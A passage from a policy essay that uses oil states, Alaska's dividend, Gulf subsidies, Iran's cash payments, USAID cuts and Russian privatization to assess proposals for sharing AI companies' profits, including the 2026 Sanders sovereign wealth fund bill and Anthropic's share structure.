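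Machines that replaced engineers, office workers and factory hands would raise national income without giving people any of these sources of power. People might still value education for its own sake, and educated citizens may be harder to deceive. Przeworski and Limongi found that education helped democracies survive, but income had a much stronger effect, even at the same level of education.

Their own explanation for this does not depend on labor. Rival groups can share income under democracy or fight to take all of it. In a rich country, the losers of an election still live well, so winning everything is less valuable. Boix and Stokes point out that the same reasoning should make rich dictators more willing to give up power. The explanation also requires the value of extra money to fall quite fast as income rises. If doubling an income of $10,000 is worth as much to someone as doubling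 an income of $1,000, wealth does not make seizing everything less tempting. It also works only if the losers get a reasonable share, which wages provide in most rich countries today. In an automated economy, that share would have to come from a dividend or widely held stock.

Boix and Stokes suspect that greater equality matters more for democracy than average income. They also suggest that owners fear democracy less if they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then cannot tax it heavily. AI could increase or reduce that fear, since software is easy to move but data centers are not.

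### Oil as a test

Oil-rich countries are the closest example of countries that got rich without needing most of their people's work. Zakaria, who wanted development to come first, made an exception for them because he thought wealth led to freedom only when people had to earn it. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil, so their finding that wealth protects democracy does not cover the countries most like an automated economy.

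In Boix and Stokes's postwar data, the link between higher income and the end of dictatorships is about twice as strong without the countries under Soviet control, and about three times as strong without oil states as well. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit the idea that oil income does less to promote democracy than other income.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. He found tentative evidence for three reasons. Governments with oil money could tax people little and spend generously on them, they could afford larger security forces, and oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that might have led them to demand democracy. Only the last reason is directly about labor. In his later book, *The Oil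 Curse* (2012), Ross puts more weight on low taxes and on rulers' ability to hide how much money they have.

Ross's research on women is a closer test of what happens to people whose work an economy doesn't need. In *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), he argued that oil production draws fewer women into paid work than export factories do, and that women therefore have less political influence. Oil-rich Algeria had fewer women in work and in parliament than its neighbors Morocco and Tunisia, which had little oil. Pippa Norris replied that religious culture explains these differences better than oil does.

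Haber and Menaldo's challenge to the link between oil and dictatorship relies on fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past. This comparison may miss harm that oil did before the data begin.

Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even protect democracy in very unequal countries. If the government can pay for schools and benefits out of oil revenue, it doesn't have to tax the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. Dunning's main example is Venezuela, which remained democratic after 1958 while the military took over in much of South America. That protection failed in the twenty-first century, when Venezuela's elected leaders dismantled its democracy. AI revenue would work the same way only if the public already owned its source, as governments usually own oil in the ground. If the money had to come from taxes on AI companies, their owners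 would have the same reason to resist democracy as the landowners and industrialists Dunning describes.

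## Payments and shares without control

Alaska's public owns the source of its oil money through the state, which holds the mineral rights on its own land. Since 1982, the state has paid almost every resident an equal dividend from a fund that invests part of the royalties. Several proposals to share AI profits copy this arrangement. Alaska's experience also challenges the voice-first view, because politicians cut the dividend by more than half even though residents could vote throughout.

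### Alaska's formula and the 2016 veto

Alaskans voted 75,588 to 38,518 in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, according to Johnston (2026) in *Fiscal Policy*. The constitutional amendment put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the fund and barred politicians from spending the principal. The amendment did not mention a dividend, which the legislature added later by ordinary law.

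The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula in that law. The state takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five years, which is about one average year's income, and divides half of that amount among eligible residents. For the 2016 dividend, Keithley's *What would the amount of the PFD have been* puts the 21 percent at $2.758 billion and half of it at $1.379 billion. After some adjustments, each eligible resident should have received $2,052.

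Oil prices had collapsed by then, and the state was short of money. The legislature approved the usual transfer, which it estimated at $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. The legislature needed the votes of three quarters of all its members to override him, and it never held a vote. Each recipient got $1,022. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

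State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the money should move automatically under the formula. The court ruled that the legislature has to appropriate it every year and that the governor can veto it. Alaska's constitution generally forbids earmarking state revenue, and the 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties going into the fund but not for income coming out. The ban was meant to protect democratic control of spending by making elected officials set priorities every year, but it also meant that an ordinary law could not guarantee people a dividend.

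No official source regularly publishes what the formula would have paid, so the last column below combines figures from Alaska Watchman (2026), Alaska Public Media (2017), Anchorage Daily News (2022), Keithley and governors' budgets. For 2026, the governor's budget office estimated $3,650, while *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026) gives roughly $3,900.

| Year | Dividend paid | Extra energy payment | Dividend under the formula |
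|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | none | $2,052 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | none | about $2,350 |
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | over $4,200 |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | about $3,640 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none | about $3,900 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $3,650–$3,900 |

The fund was doing well. Since 2018 a law has limited how much the state can draw from it each year, and that limit has risen from $2.7 billion to about $4 billion. Dividends took 38 percent of the draw in the 2019 budget year, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025), but they take about 17 percent in the 2027 budget.

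### Why voting did not stop the cuts

Votes had protected the dividend before. In 1999 the governor and most legislators wanted to use some of the fund's earnings for public services, but 83 percent of voters said no, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*. The result was advisory, but politicians followed the dividend formula for another 16 years.

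Voters were angry about the 2016 cut too. The cut was one of several reasons Walker gave up his reelection campaign in 2018, according to a Business Insider article republished by Pulse Ghana. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to pay back the missing money. But an Alaskan governor can cut spending from the budget but not add it, and legislators elected by the same voters kept refusing to fund the full dividends he proposed.

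Those legislators would have had to cut services or introduce taxes. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax. The Legislative Finance Division's *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* estimates that paying full dividends without other changes would leave a deficit of $1.8 billion and drain the state's main reserve by 2028. Will Stapp, a Republican legislator who defends the dividend, said at the forum Johnston describes that none of his colleagues who champion the full payment had publicly backed taxes to pay for it. He also recalled a man from a precinct that votes for bigger dividends asking why his child's school was closing. Many Alaskans seem to want the dividend, the services and no taxes, and candidates can win by promising all three.

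A constitutional amendment could guarantee the dividend, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house before it can go to voters. The state House rejected one in April 2024, the Juneau Empire reported.

The cuts also suit richer Alaskans. In 2026 each person received about $2,500 less than under the formula, so a family of four lost about $10,000. That is 20 percent of a $50,000 income but only 2.5 percent of a $400,000 income. Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". An income tax would have cost the richer family more. This fits the theory that rich people have influence out of proportion to their numbers, but legislators had another reason to prefer smaller dividends. ISER (2026), a University of Alaska research institute, estimates that saving $100 million by cutting dividends eliminates 375 jobs in the short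 run, compared with 1,076 for a broad cut in spending.

Still, no legislature has dared to abolish the dividend. When Stapp voted in 2026 for a dividend of $1,500, far more than Alaskans eventually got, he received abusive messages, some violent in tone. Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?* argues that payments rise in election years. Including the energy payments, they rose in 2018, 2022, 2024 and 2026, but not in 2020, and high oil prices help explain the 2022 increase. *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reports that Walker ran for governor again in 2026 on a plan to end the program with a final payment of $10,000 to everyone. That equals ten years of dividends at the current level, or less than three years under the formula.

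Alaskans still work, but their state government hardly taxes them. Robert Myers, a state senator, argued at the same forum that legislators therefore have no institutional reason to care whether the private economy grows. Alaskans' votes preserved a payment under those conditions, though a much smaller one than the law provided for. Most of the money they lost paid for services they use.

### Citizens of the Gulf monarchies

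Saudi citizens have never elected a national legislature, but for decades they have received free health care and education, cheap fuel and government jobs. In February and March 2011, after protests had brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in new spending. He promised 500,000 homes, an unemployment benefit, a minimum wage for state employees and 60,000 jobs in the ministry that runs the police. In March he also sent troops to Bahrain, whose king was suppressing a popular uprising.

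The commitment model predicts that an elite will withdraw such concessions once the danger passes, and some did shrink. The Saudi government raised gasoline prices by at least half in December 2015 and cut state employees' allowances in 2016. It introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. But oil prices had fallen by half in 2014, so the government might have made these changes even if the danger had not passed.

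The king also gave some of the money back. He restored the allowances in April 2017, when activists were calling for protests online, although the government attributed the decision to improved finances. Before the new tax began, the government started paying cash to low- and middle-income households, and those payments have continued for years.

These benefits may have lasted because the rulers expected unrest to return, as in the model when threats are frequent. The rulers also had plenty of oil money, and Saudi Arabia recruits its soldiers and police mainly from its own citizens, whose loyalty it needs.

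Qatar and the United Arab Emirates don't need most citizens' work in the private economy. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do nearly all private-sector jobs. Citizens have still kept their benefits so far, and they get far more from the state than the foreigners do. The foreign workers are essential as a group, but this hasn't given them much leverage, because employers can replace them individually and the government can deport them.

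Citizens with some political voice have had more influence over who benefits from oil money. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb argues that Kuwaitis used their elected parliament, which could remove ministers, to direct oil money toward state employees like themselves, while the Emirates' rulers favored business. But Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, and the government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. Most benefits depend on citizenship, so a ruler can end someone's benefits by revoking it, without changing the program.

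### How inflation shrank Iran's payment

In December 2010 Iran sharply raised the prices of subsidized fuel and bread and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month (about $45 at the time) in compensation. The payments came to more than a quarter of the median household's income. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that the payments made people work less overall.

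The government then left the amount unchanged for more than a decade. At 20 percent annual inflation, a fixed payment loses half its buying power in less than four years, and Iranian inflation was often higher. By early 2022 the payment had lost roughly nine tenths of its buying power, although no official had announced a cut. Foreign sanctions caused some of this inflation, but the government could have raised the payment to keep up with it.

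Iranians can vote, but unelected clerics decide who may run, so elections gave them little say over the payment. When another increase in fuel prices set off protests in November 2019, security forces killed hundreds of people, and the government began an additional payment to about 60 million. In 2022 it ended a subsidy that had kept food prices down and replaced the old payment for most people with another fixed sum, of 3 to 4 million rials.

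Alaska's formula would have avoided this problem because it pays a share of the fund's income. An AI dividend set as a share of profits would also tend to rise with prices, but a fixed sum would keep up only if the law indexed it to inflation.

### Aid from a country where recipients cannot vote

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in American foreign development aid. Within seven weeks his secretary of state announced that the government was canceling 83 percent of the programs run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had paid for medicines, food and clinics in poor countries. The agency closed as an independent body on July 1. All US foreign aid had made up only about 1 percent of federal spending.

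Congress had already approved the money. Organizations with American contracts could sue, and in March the Supreme Court let stand an order to pay them nearly $2 billion for finished work. Patients in Uganda or Mozambique had no contract to enforce. In September the Court allowed the administration to withhold $4 billion that Congress had approved for future aid.

Recipients had to depend on Americans to defend them. That summer, the administration asked Congress to cancel about $8 billion in foreign aid. Republican senators insisted on removing a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American program against HIV, which Christian groups and politicians in both parties had long supported. Congress canceled almost all of the other aid on the list.

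Recipients of American foreign aid had no labor leverage and no vote in American elections, yet the aid had lasted more than sixty years, partly because American governments thought it won allies. Citizens living on an AI dividend would have a stronger claim on their own government than aid recipients have on the American one, at least while they could vote.

### How Russians lost control of their shares

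Russia tried to give its people property instead of a payment. Beginning in October 1992, almost all of its 148 million citizens, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. They could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers for about $4 to $20. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who had advised the government, calculated that at voucher prices, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion.

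The rules favored a company's existing employees. About three quarters of firms chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51 percent of the voting shares cheaply before the public auctions began. By 1994 employees owned most of the average privatized company, and managers usually owned less than a tenth. On paper, this was one of the widest distributions of property in history.

Managers gained control first. Suppose a factory has 100 shares, of which the workers own 45, the manager 10, outsiders 30 and the state 15. The manager needs the workers' votes to keep his job, but the workers depend on him for their jobs, so he can tell them how to vote or to whom they may sell their shares. Many companies also kept their own lists of shareholders. In 1994 an aluminum smelter in Krasnoyarsk deleted a British company's large stake from its list.

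Managers could then use their control to take the profits. Suppose a manager owns a tenth of a factory and sells its goods, worth 100, to his own trading company for 80. He loses 2 on his share of the factory and gains 20 through the trading company. The other shareholders still have their shares, but little profit is left to pay them a dividend.

Next, the factory can issue 100 new shares to the trading company at a token price. The manager now controls 110 of 200 shares, or 55 percent, so he no longer needs the workers' votes. The workers still own the same number of shares, but their stake has fallen from 45 percent to 22.5 percent. If the manager also pays their wages late, they may sell him their shares to buy food.

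A Russian law that took effect in 1996 gave shareholders much better rights. Managers and new owners often ignored it because courts were weak or corrupt and regulators had little power, according to *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) by Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova. Black and Kraakman, both American lawyers, had helped draft the law.

In 1995, the Russian government borrowed money from Russian banks and gave up some of the most valuable shares it still held for the public, stakes in oil and metal companies that it had pledged as security. Some of the banks ran the auctions for these loans, which they or their allies won. One group got 45 percent of the oil company Yukos for a $159 million loan that the government never repaid. The political scientist Daniel Treisman has since argued that the auctions involved only a few companies and created fewer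 of Russia's great fortunes than people think. If he is right, what managers did inside thousands of ordinary companies matters more than the auctions.

Russians could vote during these years, and in 1995 the Communists, who opposed the sales, won more seats in parliament than any other party. But the constitution gave most power to President Boris Yeltsin, who won reelection in 1996 with help from the new tycoons' money and television stations. Voting, whether as citizens or as shareholders, did not give most people effective control over what they owned.

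### How far these cases support a rule

These five programs are well known partly because something dramatic happened to them. They cannot show how often payments fail, because a fair count would include the many public pensions and child benefits that governments have paid for decades without much notice. They do provide counterexamples to the claims that voters always get the payment the law promises them (Alaska) and that people without a vote soon lose what they have (Saudi Arabia).

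A comparison within Alaska is more informative, because it involves the same voters, politicians and money. The constitution protects the fund's principal, and nobody has spent it in fifty years. The dividend was protected only by an ordinary law, and that protection lasted until the state ran short of money. This suggests legal protection matters even where people can vote, though legislators also had their own reason to leave the principal alone, since its earnings now pay for most of their budget.

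| Benefit | Who could cancel or reduce it | What recipients could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | The legislature every year, or the governor by veto | Vote officials out, or seek a constitutional amendment | The state followed the formula until 2015, then usually paid half or less, but never stopped paying |
| Saudi jobs, services and subsidies | The king | Complain, or protest illegally | Most benefits lasted, but fuel prices and taxes rose |
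| Iran's cash payment | The government, by not raising it | Vote for approved candidates, or protest at great risk | It lost about nine tenths of its buying power before a larger payment replaced it for most people |
| American foreign aid | The president and Congress | Rely on American supporters and on contractors' lawsuits | The government canceled 83 percent of USAID's programs within seven weeks |
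| Russian vouchers and shares | Company managers, by diverting profits or issuing new shares | Sell, sue in weak courts, or vote | Most people kept little of value, while managers and a few tycoons gained control |

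## AI dividends alone or ownership with governance rights

A public that wanted a share of AI profits could ask for only a dividend like Alaska's, or also for a say in running the companies. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 include both approaches.

| Design | Who gets the money | Who votes the companies' shares | Who can end or shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income from taxes | Everyone | The present shareholders | The legislature, in any budget |
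| Public fund without votes | Everyone, through the fund | The other shareholders | The legislature, or companies that pay no dividends |
| Public fund with votes and board seats | Everyone, through the fund | The officials who run the fund | The legislature, or whoever controls those officials |
| Direct citizen control | Everyone, as members or shareholders | Citizens, or people they elect | A majority of citizens, or a government that overrides them |

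### What the companies and the White House have offered

AI companies have mostly offered money. The political scientist Andrew Hall describes their plans in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026). OpenAI's industrial policy paper proposes a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, a robot tax and a 32-hour week at full pay. Anthropic's paper of October 2025 lists sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers. Amodei later proposed a basic income or capital accounts, which would also mainly give people money. Anthropic wrote that a fund could "shape the sector's behavior", which implies some control, but OpenAI's promise of "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" need not include a vote.

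President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes that would give the government a direct share of AI companies' gains. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Divided among all Americans, that is a one-time sum of about $175 each. The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The administration has already made 30 such deals in other industries, worth $27 billion. Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) points out that the income goes back to the government with no set purpose, so citizens have no claim to it.

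Two of the deals separate a financial stake from control. In 2025 the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it took a "golden share", which gives it no claim on profits but lets the president block plant closures and moving jobs abroad. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, reportedly after officials threatened to use the share. A government can therefore have a veto without owning half of a company, though in this case only the president can use it.

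### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the most ambitious proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models (those whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations). Covered companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate those businesses from their AI operations.

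Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until a public fund held half of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the fund, so a shareholder who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. If the company later gave 10 new shares to its employees, it would owe the fund another 10. This would protect the public from the kind of dilution through which Russian workers lost much of their stake.

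Under the bill, a seven-member commission would exercise "all voting and governance rights". Citizens would neither vote the shares nor elect the commissioners, although an early report in Fortune (2026) described a fund that "gives ordinary Americans voting rights". The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

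In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board". But under the bill, the commission must elect as many directors as its shares allow. In a company with one vote per share, the fund would have exactly half the votes, and because some shareholders never vote, it could usually fill the entire board. It might fill no seats in a company whose founders hold shares with extra votes.

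The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental protection and financial solvency, even when this reduced profit. Their goals would not include raising the public's income.

In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won the November midterms, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it until January 2029. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies might also challenge it in court. The bill calls its levy a tax, but judges could see it as a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

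### What the payment would be worth

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says a 5 percent annual payout could give everyone more than $1,000. That is correct before the fund's running costs, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people. But these payments would use up the whole payout, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. To pay everyone $12,000 a year, as the OpenResearch trial paid its recipients, the fund would need about $82 trillion at the same payout rate.

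The payment also would not be guaranteed. The bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate the 5 percent, so Congress could appropriate less, or nothing. Alaska's legislature can likewise reduce or withhold the state's dividend.

The fund would also need cash, but fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. If AI companies paid out 1 percent of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person. The bill says payouts need not involve selling shares, but it doesn't clearly forbid sales. If the commission raised the full 5 percent each year by selling shares, the fund's 50 percent stake in the companies would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years, and the public would lose the votes attached to the shares sold.

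### What half of Anthropic would control

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but owning half of its ordinary shares might bring little control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. The ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds the only Class T share, which elects most of the board. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust chooses four directors and the general vote chooses three.

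If a public fund held half of the Class A shares, it would have 24.95 percent of the general vote. Even if it held all of them, the founders could still fill three board seats and the trust the other four.

The Sanders bill might go further, because it requires a company to issue new shares of every class in proportion to those outstanding, whatever its charter says. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share to the fund. The table assumes that the two shares in each class would split that class's votes equally.

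| | Half of Class A only | Also a second Class F and Class T share |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's part of the general vote (three seats) | 24.95% | 50% |
| Fund's part of the trust's vote (four seats) | None | 50% |
| Seats the fund could fill alone | None | Probably three |

In the second case, the fund and the trust would have to agree on the other four directors. If they could not agree, the sitting directors would normally stay, which would favor the trust. A court might also reject this reading, because under Anthropic's charter new stock cannot dilute the founders' share. A bill meant to give the public a voice would have to address such shares explicitly.

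The fund could gain influence later without any change in the law. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, half of which the fund would hold. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. In either case, the trust would still choose four directors.

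Anthropic designed the trust to weigh the public's interests alongside stockholders', and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But they choose their own successors, so the public cannot replace them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, both in Class N shares, which carry the same right to profits as ordinary shares but almost no votes. The two companies can accept having so few votes more easily than citizens could. Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, have contracts that govern its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights don't show that any supplier has put pressure on the company, but a public fund with the same shares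 would have no computing power to withhold.

Anthropic has also put Class N shares worth about 5 percent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price on November 20, they were worth about $75 billion, or $220 per American.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once promised to limit what its investors could earn. In 2019, the nonprofit that ran it created a company to raise money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity. If a $10 million investment came to be worth $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

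OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns when it reorganized in October 2025. In exchange, its nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In most scenarios this may be worth more than the cap, which would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. But OpenAI is more likely to become that profitable in an economy where AI has replaced most workers, and the public would then need the money most.

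The people OpenAI's profit cap was meant to benefit had no vote on removing it. Talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have gone to court, led OpenAI to give up a plan to end the nonprofit's control. That preserved a governance right, but OpenAI still dropped the cap. A company could revise any pledge to share future AI profits in the same way unless somebody outside the company could enforce it.

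### Worker directors in Germany

Germany has given workers seats on company boards for decades without giving them shares. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers choose half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. But shareholders can choose the board's chair, who breaks ties. In most companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers choose a third of the board.

In 1994 Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers a third of board seats, but kept the rule for most existing ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Worker directors had no clear effect on wages or on labor's share of income. They did not reduce investment and may have raised it. An older study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that investors valued companies about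 31 percent lower when workers held half of the seats instead of a third, but it compared companies of different sizes, so the 1994 reform provides a cleaner test.

Worker directors may do more in bad times. E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found that when an industry declined, skilled employees, but not unskilled ones, were better protected from layoffs in companies where workers held half of the board seats. The skilled employees also earned about 3 percent less, as if paying for insurance.

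The German evidence suggests that giving workers a minority of board seats, or half the seats without the deciding vote, does little to redistribute profits. It also somewhat eases the concern that any public voice would drive out investment. But worker directors are a flawed protection against automation, because only people employed at the company can elect them, and the law requires them only at companies with enough employees. A company that automated until it had 400 workers could fall below that threshold.

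### Letting citizens vote

Every citizen could instead have a voice in AI companies, for example through a share they could vote but not sell. Small investors in the United States vote only about 30 percent of their shares, and few people would study a dozen AI companies. Most would need to delegate their votes, which would give considerable power to whoever collected them.

Electing the people who run the fund might be more practical. CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, has a 13-member board, and its members elect six. The Eastern Cherokee have more control, since they elect the government that owns their casino. If Americans elected the commission in Sanders's bill, a president could not fill it with allies. But the elections would need money and public attention, and AI companies would have good reason to fund them.

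Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, would rather have governments build public AI models, which private companies would have to match or beat. They would raise the money for citizens separately, through taxes. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model far more transparent than the leading commercial models but not a serious competitor on performance. A public model that few people chose to use would put little pressure on companies.

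### Objections to public ownership

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier mainly object that a state that owns AI companies will stop regulating them properly. If stricter safety rules cut the companies' value by a tenth, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payout would fall by about $100 a person. Voters might punish the politicians responsible. They cite Norway, whose wealth fund owns oil shares and has not made oil companies greener. This example gives their objection limited support because the fund invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10 percent of a company's votes. The state holds its two-thirds stake in Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, separately from the fund.

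Taxes create much of the same conflict. A government that funded a basic income by taxing data centers' energy use would lose revenue whenever it restricted data centers. Ownership with voting rights at least lets the public choose to forgo profit, and the bill protects directors from lawsuits if they do so. But Congress would spend the fund's income, and it could press the commission to earn more.

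Conservatives worry about who would use the votes. A critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) warned that nothing would stop "the next Democratic administration" from using government stakes to steer companies. The bill's lists, party limit and protection from removal are meant to prevent this. These safeguards would work poorly if one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, because its leaders would write every list, including the candidates from the other party. The bill does not stagger the first terms, so a president could replace most of the commission at once. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals, although the law gave them similar protection. Staggered terms and lists from minority leaders would help, but a determined president might still take control of the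 commission.

A payment from AI shares would also rise and fall with the AI industry. If the fund lost 30 percent of its value, $1,020 would become about $715. The bill averages the fund's value over only one year, whereas Alaska's formula averages income over five. Linking payments to the industry makes some sense because people would receive more if AI companies took over more of the economy. But the payments would not make up for lost jobs if the companies that replaced those jobs were foreign, or if competition passed the gains to customers and left little profit. The fund could invest across many industries, but it would have to sell AI shares and give up the votes that come with them.

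The damage to investment may be the most serious problem with the bill as written. An investor might be able to buy a stake in a startup for $100 million and expect it to be worth $180 million. If the startup will owe the fund half of its shares once its sales pass $200 million, the stake will be worth only $90 million, and the investor will probably stay away. Established companies would have trouble too, because the fund must always own half of each company. Half of any new money they raised would in effect belong to the fund, at the existing shareholders' expense. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its stock sales in November, so under the bill roughly $58 billion of value would have passed to the public.

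A true one-time tax on existing companies would discourage investment less if investors believed the government would never repeat it, but governments have trouble making that promise credible. The fund could also pay for its shares in later rounds like any other investor, or take a smaller percentage. American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, fears that a government shareholder would also protect the incumbents. The bill forbids bailouts from the fund and voting its shares to coordinate competitors. But the fund would own half of every major AI company, so it would still gain little when they undercut one another's prices.

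### Public support and automatic triggers

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69 percent of adults supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, including 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans. When the question named Bernie Sanders, support was 64 percent overall and 48 percent among Republicans. Verasight surveyed 1,690 people in June and randomly gave each person one of the two versions, so each overall figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the 5-point difference between them could be chance. As Verasight describes them, neither version mentioned lost investment or who would vote the shares.

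Public support in polls does not by itself give people power. Hall argues that the AI companies' own offers will fail because no organized group exists to negotiate or enforce them. In Hall's account, major American social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal while more radical politicians threatened to replace them and workers occupied factories. Hall compares the AI companies' plans to a settlement offer made before the other side has arrived. In a spring 2026 Fox News poll that Hall cites, at most 1 percent of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue.

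Hall expected the public to demand more than the companies offered once jobs disappeared. Sanders asked for half of the companies about a month later, while unemployment was still low. The campaign group MoveOn has started a petition for his bill, which is at least the beginning of a coalition, though signing a petition does a company no harm. The companies may also have reasons to bargain early. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a public stake could insure them against regulation.

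Hall thinks the public should not accept a final settlement now, because nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace. He wants better measurement first, then commitments from companies to share profits and compensate displaced workers automatically if measured unemployment reaches a set level. This could answer the transition paradox, since people could secure the promise before losing their labor leverage.

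However, an automatic trigger still has to be enforced. A company could dispute whether AI caused the unemployment, and a legislature could repeal the law just before it took effect. The commitment would be stronger if companies gave the shares to an independent trustee at the start, with instructions to release them when the condition was met. Breaking the promise would then require taking the shares back from the trustee, which is harder than refusing to hand them over.

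A trigger based on the unemployment rate might never go off, even if millions of people had permanently lost their labor leverage, because someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. Hall cites a survey in which economists predicted that even very rapid AI progress would raise unemployment to only about 6 percent by 2030, and no higher by 2050. They expected a larger fall in the share of people working or looking for work.
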